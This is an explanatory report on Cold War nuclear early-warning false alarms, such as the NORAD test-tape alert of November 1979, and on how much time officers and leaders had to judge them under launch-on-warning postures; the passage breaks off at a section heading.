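# Nuclear early-warning false alarms and human judgment in minutes-long decision windows

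## How missile warnings are produced and who acts on them

A nuclear early-warning system is a network of satellites, radars, computers and staffed command posts that detects missiles in flight and reports them to the people who control a country's own nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union both built such networks during the Cold War, and both have had false alarms, meaning warnings of attack when no attack was under way. A worn-out part, test data in the wrong computer, or a real but harmless object can cause one. The officers on duty cannot tell at a glance whether the missiles on the display are real or what has triggered the warning, and they have minutes to decide. Four cases are well known: two at an American command centre, in November 1979 and June 1980; one at a Soviet satellite centre in September 1983, with Stanislav Petrov in charge; and one in January 1995,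 when Russian radar picked up a research rocket from Norway. In each case, people's options depended on how the warning travelled and where they sat along its route.

The missiles are ballistic, meaning that their engines burn for the first few minutes and they then coast along an arc, mostly above the atmosphere, until the warheads fall on their targets. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) starts from land and takes about 30 minutes to fly between the Soviet Union and the United States. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) can start much closer to its target and arrive sooner. Nobody can recall either kind after launch, but a bomber can turn around. This difference explains much of what the United States allowed its duty officers to do.

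### Sensors and independent confirmation

US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated the American warning network for the Senate Armed Services Committee. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, describes detection in two steps. Satellites with infrared sensors detect the heat of the missile's burning motor shortly after launch. Ground radars then detect the missile as a solid object and track its path.

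Sensor data went to four command posts, though only some of the sensors reported to all four. NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that collected and assessed missile warnings for North America, had its post inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, had one in Nebraska. The National Military Command Center (NMCC) was in the Pentagon, and an alternate NMCC was at Fort Ritchie, Maryland.

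| Sensor | What it detected | Where its data went |
|---|---|---|
| Infrared warning satellites | Burning motors of ICBMs and SLBMs, shortly after launch | Directly to all four command posts |
| PAVE PAWS radar | SLBMs off the east and west coasts, within minutes of launch | Directly to all four command posts |
| Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) radars | ICBMs, several minutes later | NORAD only |
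| Two older radars in Florida | SLBMs from the Gulf of Mexico | NORAD only |
| PARCS radar | ICBMs near the end of their flight | NORAD only |
| Cobra Dane radar, Shemya, Alaska | Objects in flight | NORAD only |

The direct lines carried data from the sensors that would first detect a submarine attack, which could destroy many of the radars and command posts. SAC and the two national command centres could therefore compare two displays for submarine-launched missiles, one fed directly by the sensors and one showing NORAD's analysis, but they had only NORAD's analysis for BMEWS tracks.

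Agreement between those two displays provided only limited confirmation of a warning, because both used data from the same satellite or radar and a fault in that sensor would show up on both. Comparing them could expose only an error that arose at NORAD or on the line from NORAD. Independent confirmation requires agreement between sensors that detect different physical effects and do not share the same faults. Hart and Goldwater called this "dual phenomenology" and considered it a fundamental feature of the American design. A hot spot in the atmosphere or on the ground can resemble a rocket plume to an infrared sensor, but no radar will track it along a missile's path. An old rocket body falling out of orbit can produce a radar track like a warhead's, but it has no burning motor for an infrared sensor to detect.

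Analysts at the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas thought the chance of a satellite system and a radar system giving matching false alarms at the same moment was "infinitesimal". The National Security Archive (2019), a research institute at George Washington University, published their study in a collection of declassified papers on launch on warning and commented that later analysts were less certain. The estimate holds only while the satellite and radar data stay separate. If both run through one computer, a fault in that computer can produce matching false reports. Confirmation also takes time, since the radars detect a missile some minutes after the satellites do.

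Designers faced another trade-off in setting the satellites' sensitivity. The system compared each heat signature with those from earlier Soviet launches, and it had to be sensitive enough to miss nothing without overwhelming operators with irrelevant reports. Hart and Goldwater called this balance "a continuing problem". William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, pointed out in *Items of Interest from the NMCC Visit* (Odom, 1978) that the satellites recorded launches somewhere in the world almost every day. American crews therefore knew what a real launch looked like, though they had never seen a mass attack.

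Inside Cheyenne Mountain, the data went through a chain of computers that the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, had criticised for years. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) describes how they were arranged. A communications segment received the data, then formatted and routed messages; one of its two machines handled live traffic while the other ran as a backup. GAO judged this segment the most critical element because it controlled all communications. A second segment processed the warning data and displayed the results, and a third kept track of satellites and debris in orbit. NORAD then sent warning messages to the other command posts, along with an assessment of how much confidence it had in them. It also sent filler messages over the same circuits around the clock so that the command posts could see that the lines were working.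 A count of missiles on a screen at SAC had passed through a sensor, several computers and a long-distance line, and a fault in any of them could have produced it.

### The American conference calls

When the data showed a possible threat or were ambiguous, officers at the four command posts conferred. The lowest level of call, the missile display conference, joined the duty officers and took place several times a day on average, often only because a sensor had changed position. It ended when NORAD's commander judged whether the data showed a threat to North America.

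If he thought a threat possible, the next step was a threat assessment conference, which brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to determine the nature of the threat and order preliminary steps to help forces survive. The conference did not include the president, but the White House did hear of it. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski that the White House switchboard put him on the line at this level two or three times a year. (The SIOP, or Single Integrated Operational Plan, was the American nuclear war plan.) Accounts differ slightly on who convened the conference. Hart and Goldwater say in their general description that NORAD's commander made the decision, but in their narrative the NMCC's duty officer also convened a conference himself. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, recorded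 NORAD and the NMCC convening one together.

The highest level was the missile attack conference, which Hart and Goldwater described as bringing in all senior personnel, including the president. As of October 1980, nobody had convened one for a real warning. The National Security Archive (2024) gives a slightly different account, in which the most senior person on the line decided whether the president was needed. Carter took part in a rehearsal in October 1977. His deputy national security adviser, David Aaron, remembered that more than 20 people were on the call, that Carter had never met most of them, and that he asked how he could take advice from people he did not know.

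In addition to these three levels, there was a special call, code-named NUCFLASH, for an accidental or unexplained launch or detonation. It would have connected Brzezinski, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs even without proof of a deliberate attack.

The officers who monitored the warning screens could do a good deal to protect American forces, but they could not order an attack. SAC's duty controller could order bomber and tanker crews to board their aircraft and start the engines, and until June 1980 his instructions were to alert them on any indication of missile attack. This is a protective step, an action that helps forces or leaders survive and can be undone a few minutes later. Hart and Goldwater defended it as prudent because parked aircraft have very little time to escape. The NMCC's duty officer could convene conferences. When a threat assessment conference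 was convened, at least one airborne command post (an aircraft from which commanders could direct forces if their headquarters were destroyed) normally began preparing for take-off. Sending the bombers on to attack required many further steps, all controlled by senior civilian and military leaders. Launching missiles required an order from the president or, in his place, the secretary of defense.

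The Americans also kept attack assessment, which was NORAD's job, separate from the response, much of which SAC would have carried out. Hart and Goldwater found nobody in the Defense Department who wanted to merge the two functions, though they admitted that the department had hardly studied the question and that the case for separation was mostly intuition.

### The Soviet chain of command

Evidence about the Soviet system is much thinner and comes mostly from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, reconstructs the most likely sequence in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025). In his account, Soviet satellite data passed from one command post to the next, whereas American data went to four at once. The satellites' command centre at Serpukhov-15, in the Kaluga region, reported to the command post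 of the early-warning army, which ran both the satellites and the radars. That post added its own assessment and forwarded the warning to the main command centre of the Air Defence Forces, then a separate service. The warning went next to the command centre of the General Staff, the first post in the sequence with authority to act.

A computer at the satellite centre classified the signals and raised the alarm, at levels such as "a single target", "a group of targets" or "a massive launch". Some alarms seem to have gone all the way up the chain of command automatically, with human assessments following, although Podvig is not sure which ones. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Did Stanislav Petrov save the world in 1983?* (2022) recounts that the satellites' designers were proud of this arrangement because it left the assessment to computers. The officer on duty could check the equipment,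 look at the picture from the satellite's sensors and telephone his opinion to the next level. He could not stop an automatic alarm from going up or start anything that might lead to a launch. His opinion could still influence the people above him, who saw less of the raw data.

Once the General Staff had validated an alarm, its duty officer would call the political and military leaders over the secure Kavkaz network. The call probably had to include the general secretary of the Communist Party (later the Russian president), the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they could use their portable Cheget terminals, or "nuclear suitcases", to send what Podvig calls the preliminary command.

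This preliminary command brought the Soviet launch system into working condition, because in peacetime the system was physically incapable of carrying out a launch order. The command did not launch any missiles. The General Staff would then wait for positive confirmation of the attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Only after that could the leaders issue the launch order, and they could also choose not to. Podvig cites an interview with a Soviet weapons expert which suggests that they might have treated a single missile, or even a single explosion, as an accident and not retaliated.

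Because the preliminary command did not launch any missiles, the threshold for sending it was "not prohibitively high", in Podvig's words. But sending it was not trivial, because it also authorised at least one reserve command post to issue the launch order if that post confirmed nuclear explosions and established that the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were gone. It is unknown how much freedom the reserve crew would have had. Soviet planners discussed making this last stage fully automatic, but the documents Podvig relies on indicate that the system never ran in that mode.

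### Launch on warning and retaliation after ride-out

The danger of a false alarm depends on how a government plans to respond to a real attack. Dvorkin (2015), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, distinguishes three types of nuclear strike that came out of the Cold War: a first strike, a launch on warning and a retaliatory strike. Launch on warning means firing missiles on sensor data alone, before any enemy warhead has exploded. A retaliatory strike means riding out the attack and responding with whatever weapons survive. A government that relies on retaliation can misjudge a warning for half an hour with little consequence, because it waits to see whether warheads explode before it responds. Under launch on warning, the government must judge the warning correctly before any warheads could arrive.

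The United States added a launch-on-warning option to its war plan on 1 October 1979, less than six weeks before the first of the four false alarms. The planners called it "launch under attack", and the Joint Chiefs defined it as a launch after warning of an attack and "prior to first impact". The president could choose or refuse it, and officials disagreed from the start about whether it was wise. Odom wanted it withdrawn because he thought the warning systems could not reliably show that American ICBMs were under attack.

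Around 1970, Soviet planners chose to ride out an attack before retaliating, according to the Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Does Russia have a launch-on-warning posture?* (2019). Podvig attributes this partly to geography, since the Soviet Union had no radars far enough forward to give its leaders time to decide. Satellites could later confirm an attack but did not add much time. He also argues that American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to disarm the Soviet force, so enough of it would survive to retaliate. In the early 1980s the military began moving towards what Podvig calls launch under attack, by which he means firing after the first warheads have exploded, while the enemy's strike is still in progress. The Joint Chiefs use the same term but include launching on sensor data alone, and this difference is a continuing source of confusion.

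Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer who became a leading critic of rapid launch, disputed this account. He argued that launch on warning became central to Soviet and then Russian planning as the sensors improved. The National Security Archive cautions that no definitive information is available. Podvig's version has more detailed support, including interviews with people who worked on the Soviet system. It also fits the two-stage procedure, which would make little sense for a force that meant to fire at the first alarm. He concedes that the system could technically have launched on warning. Russia's published doctrine has since moved toward launch on warning. In the 2020 text, Russia reserves the right to use nuclear weapons on "reliable data" of a ballistic missile launch against it or its allies, and the 2024 text extends this to a massive launch of air and space weapons.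 Podvig thinks such statements may serve mainly to keep an attacker guessing. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project reported that by 2025 Russia's warning satellites seemed to be down to three, which is also some reason for caution about taking the statements at face value.

### Time to doubt, time to judgment, time to cause

Each kind of action has its own decision window, the time between a warning and the last moment when that action is still possible. To compare the four incidents with those windows, this report separates three intervals that popular accounts tend to conflate. Time to doubt is how long it took someone to suspect that the warning was wrong. Time to judgment is how long it took the people responsible for assessing the warning to declare it false. Time to cause is how long it took to learn what had produced it.

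Doubting an alarm, rejecting it and finding its cause can take vastly different amounts of time. An officer who calls a radar site and hears that its screens are empty may doubt an alarm within a minute, his commander may reject it a few minutes later, and engineers may need weeks to find the fault. Only the first two steps have to happen within the decision window. If people repeatedly reached a sound judgment in minutes while the cause remained unknown for days, they did not need to understand the fault, but they did need to understand the system well enough to know which other evidence to check. If they had to find the cause before they could judge the alarm, a few extra minutes would have helped very little.

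Some intervals are harder to establish than others. A commander's declaration may leave an entry in a log, and an engineering inquiry usually leaves a report, but often the only evidence of when someone doubted a warning is what that person remembered years afterwards.

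## How many minutes there are, and for which decisions

The time available after a missile warning depends on which missile is coming and how the recipients of the warning plan to respond. A president who wants to launch before impact has only part of an ICBM's 30-minute flight to decide, and a missile from a submarine near the coast can leave only a few minutes in total after the first radar report.

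### A land-based missile

Suppose a Russian ICBM will hit an American missile silo 30 minutes after launch. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, a study of American launch authority for the Federation of American Scientists, estimates that the Pentagon could send out a president's order in one minute. ICBM crews could fire as little as two minutes after receiving it. The president therefore has to give the order by minute 27 for the silo's missile to launch before the silo is hit.

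Satellites detect a launch almost immediately, but radars can't independently confirm it until about ten minutes into the flight. The officers then have to assess the data, connect the president and brief him. Nobody has published firm times for these three steps, so the table uses assumed times. These are roughly in line with a real alert in March 1980, when Odom was on the conference call within a minute and the officers resolved the alert in five minutes.

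| Step | Minutes taken | Minutes since launch |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch and radars confirm it | 10 | 10 |
| Officers assess the data on a conference call | 3 (assumed) | 13 |
| The president joins the call | 1 (assumed) | 14 |
| Advisers describe the attack and the options | 3 (assumed) | 17 |
| The president decides | 10 (what is left) | 27 |
| The Pentagon sends the order | 1 | 28 |
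| Crews launch the missiles | 2 | 30 |

Ten minutes is a generous estimate because it doesn't subtract the time needed to wake the president, move him to a bunker or get the missiles clear of their silos before the warheads land, but it is close to the usual published figures. Bruce Blair told The Japan Times (2017) that the president would have at most 10 minutes to decide whether to fire the ICBMs, and the Congressional Research Service cites analysts who put it at less than 10.

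Other estimates are much shorter. In *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, the arms control specialist Jeffrey Lewis estimates that the president would have two or three minutes at best to decide. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Next Nuclear Age* summarises a scenario in which the defence secretary tells the president to decide within two minutes or risk losing the ability to retaliate. The non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative subtracts only the two minutes needed to launch and gets 28 minutes, but that includes detection, assessment and briefing as well as the decision.

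Much of the disagreement is about how long the checking takes. If the officers in the table needed ten minutes to assess the data instead of three, the president would have three minutes left, which is Lewis's figure. They could also call him on the basis of satellite data alone, which would give him about nine more minutes, but he would be deciding without radar confirmation. Checking and deciding must both fit in the same half hour, so giving the president more time can mean he decides on weaker evidence.

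The time available also depends on how the officers read the warning. General Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that they would normally bring in progressively more senior people, and the president if necessary, but would probably call him immediately if the screens showed a massive surprise attack. A small or ambiguous warning would therefore tend to reach him later, after more people had examined it.

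### Where "three to seven minutes" comes from

Popular accounts often give a president three to seven minutes. The figure appears in the 1996 memoir of Robert Gates, a former National Security Council staff member who later ran the CIA and the Pentagon. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reprints the passage, in which Gates recounts what Brzezinski had told him about the false alarm of November 1979 and writes that Brzezinski knew the president had three to seven minutes to order retaliation. The figure is therefore a second-hand recollection, and Gates does not show how anyone calculated it.

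The figure of three to seven minutes in Gates's memoir is still reasonable for its time. The National Security Archive reports that the BMEWS radars gave about 15 minutes of warning when they entered service in the early 1960s. A president who waited for them would have had confirmation around minute 15 instead of minute 10, leaving five minutes to decide if the other steps in the table were unchanged. American coastal radars of the 1960s also gave three to seven minutes of warning of a submarine launch. Nothing connects the two figures, but the match makes it possible that Brzezinski had submarines in mind.

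Ronald Reagan complained in his memoir of having "six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar scope". His figure is in the same range and, like Brzezinski's, applies only to the decision whether to launch before the warheads arrive.

### A submarine missile: the Mount Hebo alarm

At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the NMCC put Odom on a threat assessment conference. The radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, one of three on the West Coast, had reported a submarine-launched missile that would come down 150 nautical miles off the Oregon coast. In a memo to Brzezinski that day, Odom called it "a very chilling experience" to hear NORAD repeat that it had high confidence in the system while he wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

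Launching on warning would have been barely possible in that time. Sending an order and firing the ICBMs takes about three minutes by Knight-Boyle's figures, which would have left one or two minutes to find the president, explain the situation and get a decision. A missile from a nearby submarine would probably reach the capital or a bomber base well before any attacking ICBM reached the silos, so the president could be dead while the missiles in the silos were still intact.

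Under the rules, the NMCC's duty officer should have started a NUCFLASH call to bring in senior officials. He considered it but held off. No second radar had confirmed the track, and the predicted time of impact was passing with no sign of an impact. Odom thought calling the senior officials would have achieved little. He wrote that he could have put Brzezinski and the president on the line instantly, but they would have had only uncertain data "on which no confident decision could have been made". Extra time would have helped only if it had brought more evidence.

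For submarine launches, that evidence was thinner than the American design intended. A year earlier, Odom (1978), in *Follow-up Actions on Your SAC/NORAD Trip*, had warned Brzezinski that the warning satellites at times had blind spots that submarines "could easily shoot through ... undetected" until the new PAVE PAWS coastal radars were working. A lack of satellite data therefore could not rule out a launch. The duty officer relied on the absence of a track from another radar. Such a track would have been a useful check on a fault at Mount Hebo, but not confirmation by a different kind of sensor.

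NORAD's "high confidence" was also easy to misunderstand, because a radar can work perfectly without giving any reason to believe that the object it tracks is a weapon. A few weeks before, the PARCS radar had reported a track with high confidence, and Odom noted that the report was accurate because the radar had correctly tracked an object falling out of orbit.

The officers dismissed the Mount Hebo warning within minutes, but accounts differ on what the radar saw. Hart and Goldwater say it picked up a rocket body in a low orbit, close to re-entry, and the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980* also attributes the alarm to a space object. But *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* (Odom, 1979), written two days after the event, says that investigation had made a decaying Soviet object look "less probable",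 that there was no sign of a malfunction, and that the radar's software should have been able to tell the two apart. Odom thought the cause might never be known. The senators reported a year later and may have drawn on further work, though they cite none.

The incident was especially significant to Odom because the launch-on-warning option had entered the American war plan two days earlier. He cited the alarm to Brzezinski as background for a further memo on the plan.

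### Three decisions with different deadlines

| Decision | Deadline for an ICBM attack | Deadline for a nearby submarine launch | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective steps, such as starting bomber engines | A minute or two after the warning | Immediately | Yes |
| Launch on warning | About 27 minutes after launch, with perhaps 2 to 10 minutes for the president | A minute or two, if it is possible at all | No |
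| Retaliation after ride-out | None set by the incoming missiles | None set by the incoming missiles | No, but the explosions have shown that the attack is real |

A country can retaliate after riding out an attack only if someone with authority survives, along with some weapons and a way to send launch orders. How long these last depends on how the country has built its forces and command posts, and warning sensors cannot extend that time.

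The evidence needed for each decision depends on what a mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real, *B* the benefit of acting if it is, and *C* the cost of acting if it is not. Acting makes sense when the expected benefit, *pB*, is greater than the expected cost, (1 − *p*)*C*. Rearranged, the condition is:

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

For starting engines, *C* is fuel and lost sleep, while *B* may be the survival of a bomber force. If *B* is 10,000 times *C*, a probability of attack of about one in 10,000 is enough to justify starting them. For launch on warning, *C* is a nuclear war started by mistake, and *B* is the use of missiles that would otherwise be lost. If *C* is 99 times *B*, the president needs to be 99% sure that the attack is real. These ratios are illustrations, but no plausible choice would bring the two thresholds close together. The more weapons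 a country expects to keep after an attack, the smaller *B* becomes for launch on warning, and the more certain the president would have to be.

The alert of 14 March 1980 showed how early protective steps can begin. Soviet submarines fired missiles from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, during troop training. Such launches were not unusual, but one missile's "fan" included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The fan is the area where a missile might still land, given its track so far. Odom recorded that SAC changed its readiness at 9.30 p.m. At 9.32 the threat assessment conference began and the president's emergency command aircraft started rolling. Five minutes later the officers had established that the missiles were coming down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East, and ended the conference.

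SAC had thus acted two minutes before the conference that was supposed to assess the threat. Odom thought the duty officers might have avoided the conference but that it was prudent to call it. (Odom mentions two missiles. Hart and Goldwater list four and date the event 15 March, as it already was by Greenwich time.) The missiles were real, but a few more minutes of tracking showed where they would land, so the officers did not need to know what Soviet commanders intended. Tracking may not provide that answer for newer weapons. Knight-Boyle points out that a hypersonic glide vehicle can change course after it separates from its rocket, so crews probably could not predict its target.

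Protective steps are riskier if the other side can see them. An adversary that detects bombers starting up may alert its own forces, and the first country may take that alert as proof that its original warning was true. The danger would grow with each step, even if every step was reversible. After the false alarms of June 1980, journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet duty officers might set off such a "chain reaction" when they saw signs of an American alert. According to the National Security Archive, an unnamed defence official would not rule it out and said he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. Brezhnev had already complained privately to Carter about the November 1979 alarm, though it is unclear whether Soviet intelligence had noticed the alert before newspapers reported it.

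This possibility raises *C*, especially in a crisis, when each side is watching the other closely. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who studied these alarms, argued that they could have turned out worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious tension. The Kuril launches make such a coincidence easy to imagine. But the known accounts of the American alerts describe no Soviet alert in response, and Podvig notes that the Soviet Union did not keep its own bombers on high alert, so it had less that could respond within minutes. The danger seems real but dependent on circumstances, and the sensible precaution is to make the first steps quick and inconspicuous. After June 1980, SAC narrowed its own rule by telling duty officers to compare sources, under most conditions, before alerting the crews.

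### Why satellites gave Soviet leaders little extra time

Soviet satellites added little warning time, even though detecting a launch at once would seem to give a government most of the missile's half-hour flight as warning. Podvig attributes this to the Soviet Union's lack of forward radars. American radars in Greenland, Britain and Alaska could detect Soviet missiles well before they reached the United States, while Soviet radars would have detected American missiles much later in their flight.

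This is because leaders who will act only when satellites and radars agree can't make an informed decision until the slower of the two reports. Suppose, for illustration, that the radars detect the missiles ten minutes before impact and that assessment, the conference and the launch take nine minutes. The leaders have one minute to decide. If a satellite also reports 28 minutes before impact, the radar report confirms an earlier warning, but the leaders still have one minute. They gain time only if they are prepared to launch on the satellite report alone, which Podvig thinks would have been extremely risky.

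With the extra minutes from the early satellite report, officers could have checked their equipment and brought the leadership together on the Kavkaz network, and the leaders could have sent the preliminary command. But the satellites could not make a launch before impact safe. Soviet planners instead put much of their effort into surviving an attack. Podvig describes a programme to harden the missile force so that an ICBM could still be launched after warheads had hit neighbouring silos. One Soviet document assumed that only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive an attack, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

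A force that did not have to launch on warning could tolerate slow correction of a false alarm. On 13 January 1978 the commander of a Soviet radar unit in the Far East ran his combat computer in training mode to demonstrate it to a visiting party official, and did not tell his superiors. The computer reported a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff. The early-warning army's command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the projected impact. Podvig reports that nobody had activated the launch procedure. If Soviet leaders had planned to launch on warning, they would have had little or no time left to decide when they learned that there was no attack.

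### The argument over launch on warning

*Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019) is the fullest recent defence of keeping prompt options. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, produced it after Congress required an independent study of ways to give the president more time. Chambers and colleagues argue that a visible ability to use nuclear weapons quickly complicates an enemy's planning and so makes an attack less likely. They name three situations in which speed might matter: restoring deterrence after an enemy has used nuclear weapons, striking enemy weapons before they are used, and using American weapons before an attack destroys them or cuts them off from command.

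Only the last of these is clearly an argument for launching on sensor data within minutes. The other two could unfold over hours or days, which Chambers and colleagues also count as constrained time, and in the first the United States would already know that nuclear weapons had exploded. One can therefore accept most of the case for prompt forces and still reject launch on warning. Chambers and colleagues concede that a short deadline raises the risk of miscalculation and that giving up prompt use could lower it. They recommend against giving it up because the president would lose an option in an extreme case, and adversaries and allies would know it. Their summary does not quantify the deterrent benefit or the risk, so the recommendation is a judgement about which is larger.

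Critics first point out that warnings are uncertain. Greg Weaver, a former senior official on the Joint Staff, told Knight-Boyle that confidence in a warning can be very high but that there is "almost no such thing as absolute certainty". The critics add that ICBMs in silos create a deadline, because their positions are fixed and an attack may destroy them unless the president fires them first. William Perry, a former defense secretary, and Tom Collina, an arms control analyst, argue that this pushes a president towards launching. Some strategists would remove the deadline by scrapping the ICBMs, leaving submarines at sea as the main force for retaliation.

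Supporters of the present posture answer that the president never has to launch. In *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, an overview for the Council on Foreign Relations, Dumbacher reports their argument that American forces can survive a first strike and that a warning creates no duty to respond. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the system is automatic, but it also weakens the case for launching early, because if enough weapons survive, there is little to gain by firing on a warning that might be false. A president who has just heard that he will lose his land-based missiles within minutes would still be under pressure to launch, and a formal right to wait may not count for much at that moment.

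The critics' position is harder to defend when the attack targets the command system, because surviving submarines may be useless if nobody can send them an order. Chambers and colleagues identify this loss of contact as a source of time pressure in a large attack, and they consider a strike on the national leadership the most worrying threat to decision time. Launch on warning would add little to the American ability to retaliate if the president and his successors could count on communications surviving, but without that assurance, waiting might mean giving up retaliation altogether. The dispute therefore depends more on whether command posts and radio links would survive than on how many missiles would, and both sides have reason to support making those links more robust.

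One compromise is to "decide under attack". The president would choose to retaliate while the missiles were in flight but order the military to hold its fire until a set time. This guards against the loss of the president without firing anything on sensor data alone, and it resembles the Soviet preliminary command, which also separated permission from launch. Dumbacher thinks this compromise is unlikely to be adopted because of problems with deterrence and reassuring allies. It would also be hard to ensure that someone could cancel the order if the warning turned out to be false, even if communications had failed for an unrelated reason.

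Judging by the published arguments, the critics have the better case as long as enough forces and communications would survive a first strike. Several of the remedies that Chambers and colleagues propose would help under either policy. Training the president's advisers and giving them clearer displays would let people use the same minutes better. Noticing signs of an impending attack earlier and assessing the damage faster afterwards would give them more time to prepare a response.

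### American and Russian postures

The United States keeps the option to launch on warning but does not formally depend on it. Dumbacher writes that the Biden administration's 2022 policy confirmed that American forces could withstand a first strike and that presidents need not rely on launching under attack. A Pentagon report of November 2024 reaffirmed that only the president can order nuclear use. When Dumbacher wrote in late 2025, the Trump administration had not yet said in its own defence strategy whether it would keep the 2022 approach, and she thought changes to retaliation policy were unlikely. Whatever the declared policy, the launch system is still built for speed. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that roughly 2,000 nuclear weapons are on alert worldwide.

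When Podvig wrote in February 2025, Russia's latest doctrine was the one issued on 19 November 2024. It extended the 2020 provision on warning data to aircraft, cruise missiles and other air and space weapons, and it does not explicitly require the attacking weapons to be nuclear. Podvig thinks the doctrine implies that an attack must threaten Russia's sovereignty or territorial integrity, but that its drafters probably left this vague on purpose.

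The 2024 wording widens the range of warnings that could matter. Aircraft and cruise missiles fly much more slowly than ballistic missiles, so a warning about them may leave hours instead of minutes. But the warning is harder to interpret, because an aircraft can turn back and a cruise missile may carry a conventional warhead. Podvig is confident that Russia can detect a ballistic missile attack, but says only that it may be able to detect a massive air attack.

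He doubts that the command procedure has changed as much as the doctrine, because the conditions that led Soviet planners to prefer waiting still exist. But he says a real move to launch on warning would definitely make false alarms more dangerous.

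## Checking one source against another: NORAD, 9 November 1979

On the morning of 9 November 1979, NORAD's computers reported that about 1,400 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. A simulated attack written for a software test had entered the live warning system. Officers rejected the warning within minutes by comparing NORAD's display with the satellites and radars that should have been supplying its data.

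The fullest account from the time is a memo to President Carter from his defense secretary, Harold Brown. Odom (1979) forwarded it to Brzezinski in *NORAD False Alarm*, commenting that the president should have a chance to read it, "if only for the record". Nick Travaglini, who works in the software industry, used documents that the National Security Archive published in 2020 to piece together what happened inside the computers. *Epic Incidents of History* (Travaglini, 2023) gives more technical detail than Brown's memo. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* is only two sentences long but includes two useful times.

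Popular accounts often get the hour wrong. UPI (2019) says analysts were looking at their monitors at 3 a.m., but *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, by the MIT researcher Geoffrey Forden, says the false alarm began shortly before 9 a.m. The later time fits better with Travaglini's finding that officers were preparing that morning for a test later in the day. The 3 a.m. version probably comes from the story of Brzezinski's night-time phone call, which may have happened in June 1980.

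The sources together give this rough sequence, although they may not all have started the clock at the same moment.

| Time since the false data appeared | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Simulated missiles appear at NORAD, and its computers send the warning to other command posts | Brown's memo |
| Under 1 minute | Officers at SAC and the NMCC notice anomalies | Brown's memo |
| About 1 minute | NORAD's staff also find inconsistencies, and an NMCC officer convenes a threat assessment conference | Brown's memo, Travaglini |
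| 3 minutes | The test data stop | Air Force Historical Foundation |
| Under 6 minutes | The conference judges the attack "spurious" | Brown's memo |
| 8 minutes | NORAD gives its assessment that no attack is under way | Air Force Historical Foundation |

### Why the warning was convincing

The simulated attack looked like the one American planners feared most, as one would expect of a good test scenario. Forden describes a massive strike aimed at the American command system and nuclear forces. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, also says it had the pattern of an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles, and that earlier false warnings had been easier to doubt. Brown told Carter that NORAD's staff could not immediately tell the warning was false and were right to begin the procedures for a mass raid.

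The same attack also appeared in several places at once. Together, the accounts by Forden and the National Security Archive show that it appeared at all four American command posts. NORAD's system also sent such warnings automatically to command centres in Canada and Britain. Wright notes that the alarm's appearance in several places made it look like more than a local glitch.

But the screens all repeated the output of NORAD's computers, so their agreement was not independent evidence of an attack. Suppose that a display has a one-in-1,000 chance of showing a false attack on a given day. Four displays that failed independently would all be wrong on the same day once in a trillion days, but if one computer feeds all four, that happens once in 1,000 days. In that case, an officer who telephones the other three posts to ask what they see learns nothing about whether the computer is right.

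NORAD's backup computer did not help either. According to Travaglini, the two machines in the communications segment were running in a "hot/shadow" mode, in which both processed the same data. One could take over if the other broke down, but both would accept a false message in the correct format.

### The check that exposed it

Brown said the doubts arose within the first minute because SAC and the NMCC had direct lines from the sensors. Those lines could expose an error only if it arose at NORAD, as this one did.

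NORAD staff had to check the display against the sensors. Brown reported that the infrared satellites had detected none of the launches on the display, and that the satellites and their transmission links were working normally. The radars were also working and had detected no submarine-launched missiles, although the display showed more than 200 on their way. Forden adds that officers reviewed the raw satellite data, and Travaglini names the PAVE PAWS coastal radars among the sources they checked. Travaglini also mentions a simpler clue, that the time of day in the scenario did not match the actual time.

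An empty radar screen is evidence against an attack only if the radar is working and the missiles would have been within its view. The officers could check the equipment to confirm that it was working. The size of the simulated attack helped them judge whether the missiles would have been in view. Satellites might miss a single missile, like the one reported at Mount Hebo, because of a gap in coverage, but it is much less plausible that more than 200 could get past every working satellite and coastal radar.

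At minute six, the radars could not yet have ruled out the whole attack. They need about ten minutes after launch to detect an ICBM coming from the Soviet Union, so the screens at the northern radar sites would normally have been empty if the simulated ICBMs had only just been launched. The officers had to rely on the satellites for that part of the attack. Both the satellites and the radars should have detected the submarine missiles, which Brown cited when he described the radar evidence.

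Officers could make these comparisons without knowing about the software test. Brown's account suggests that those at SAC and the NMCC began to doubt the warning because the data were inconsistent, before anyone had explained why.

### Six minutes or eight

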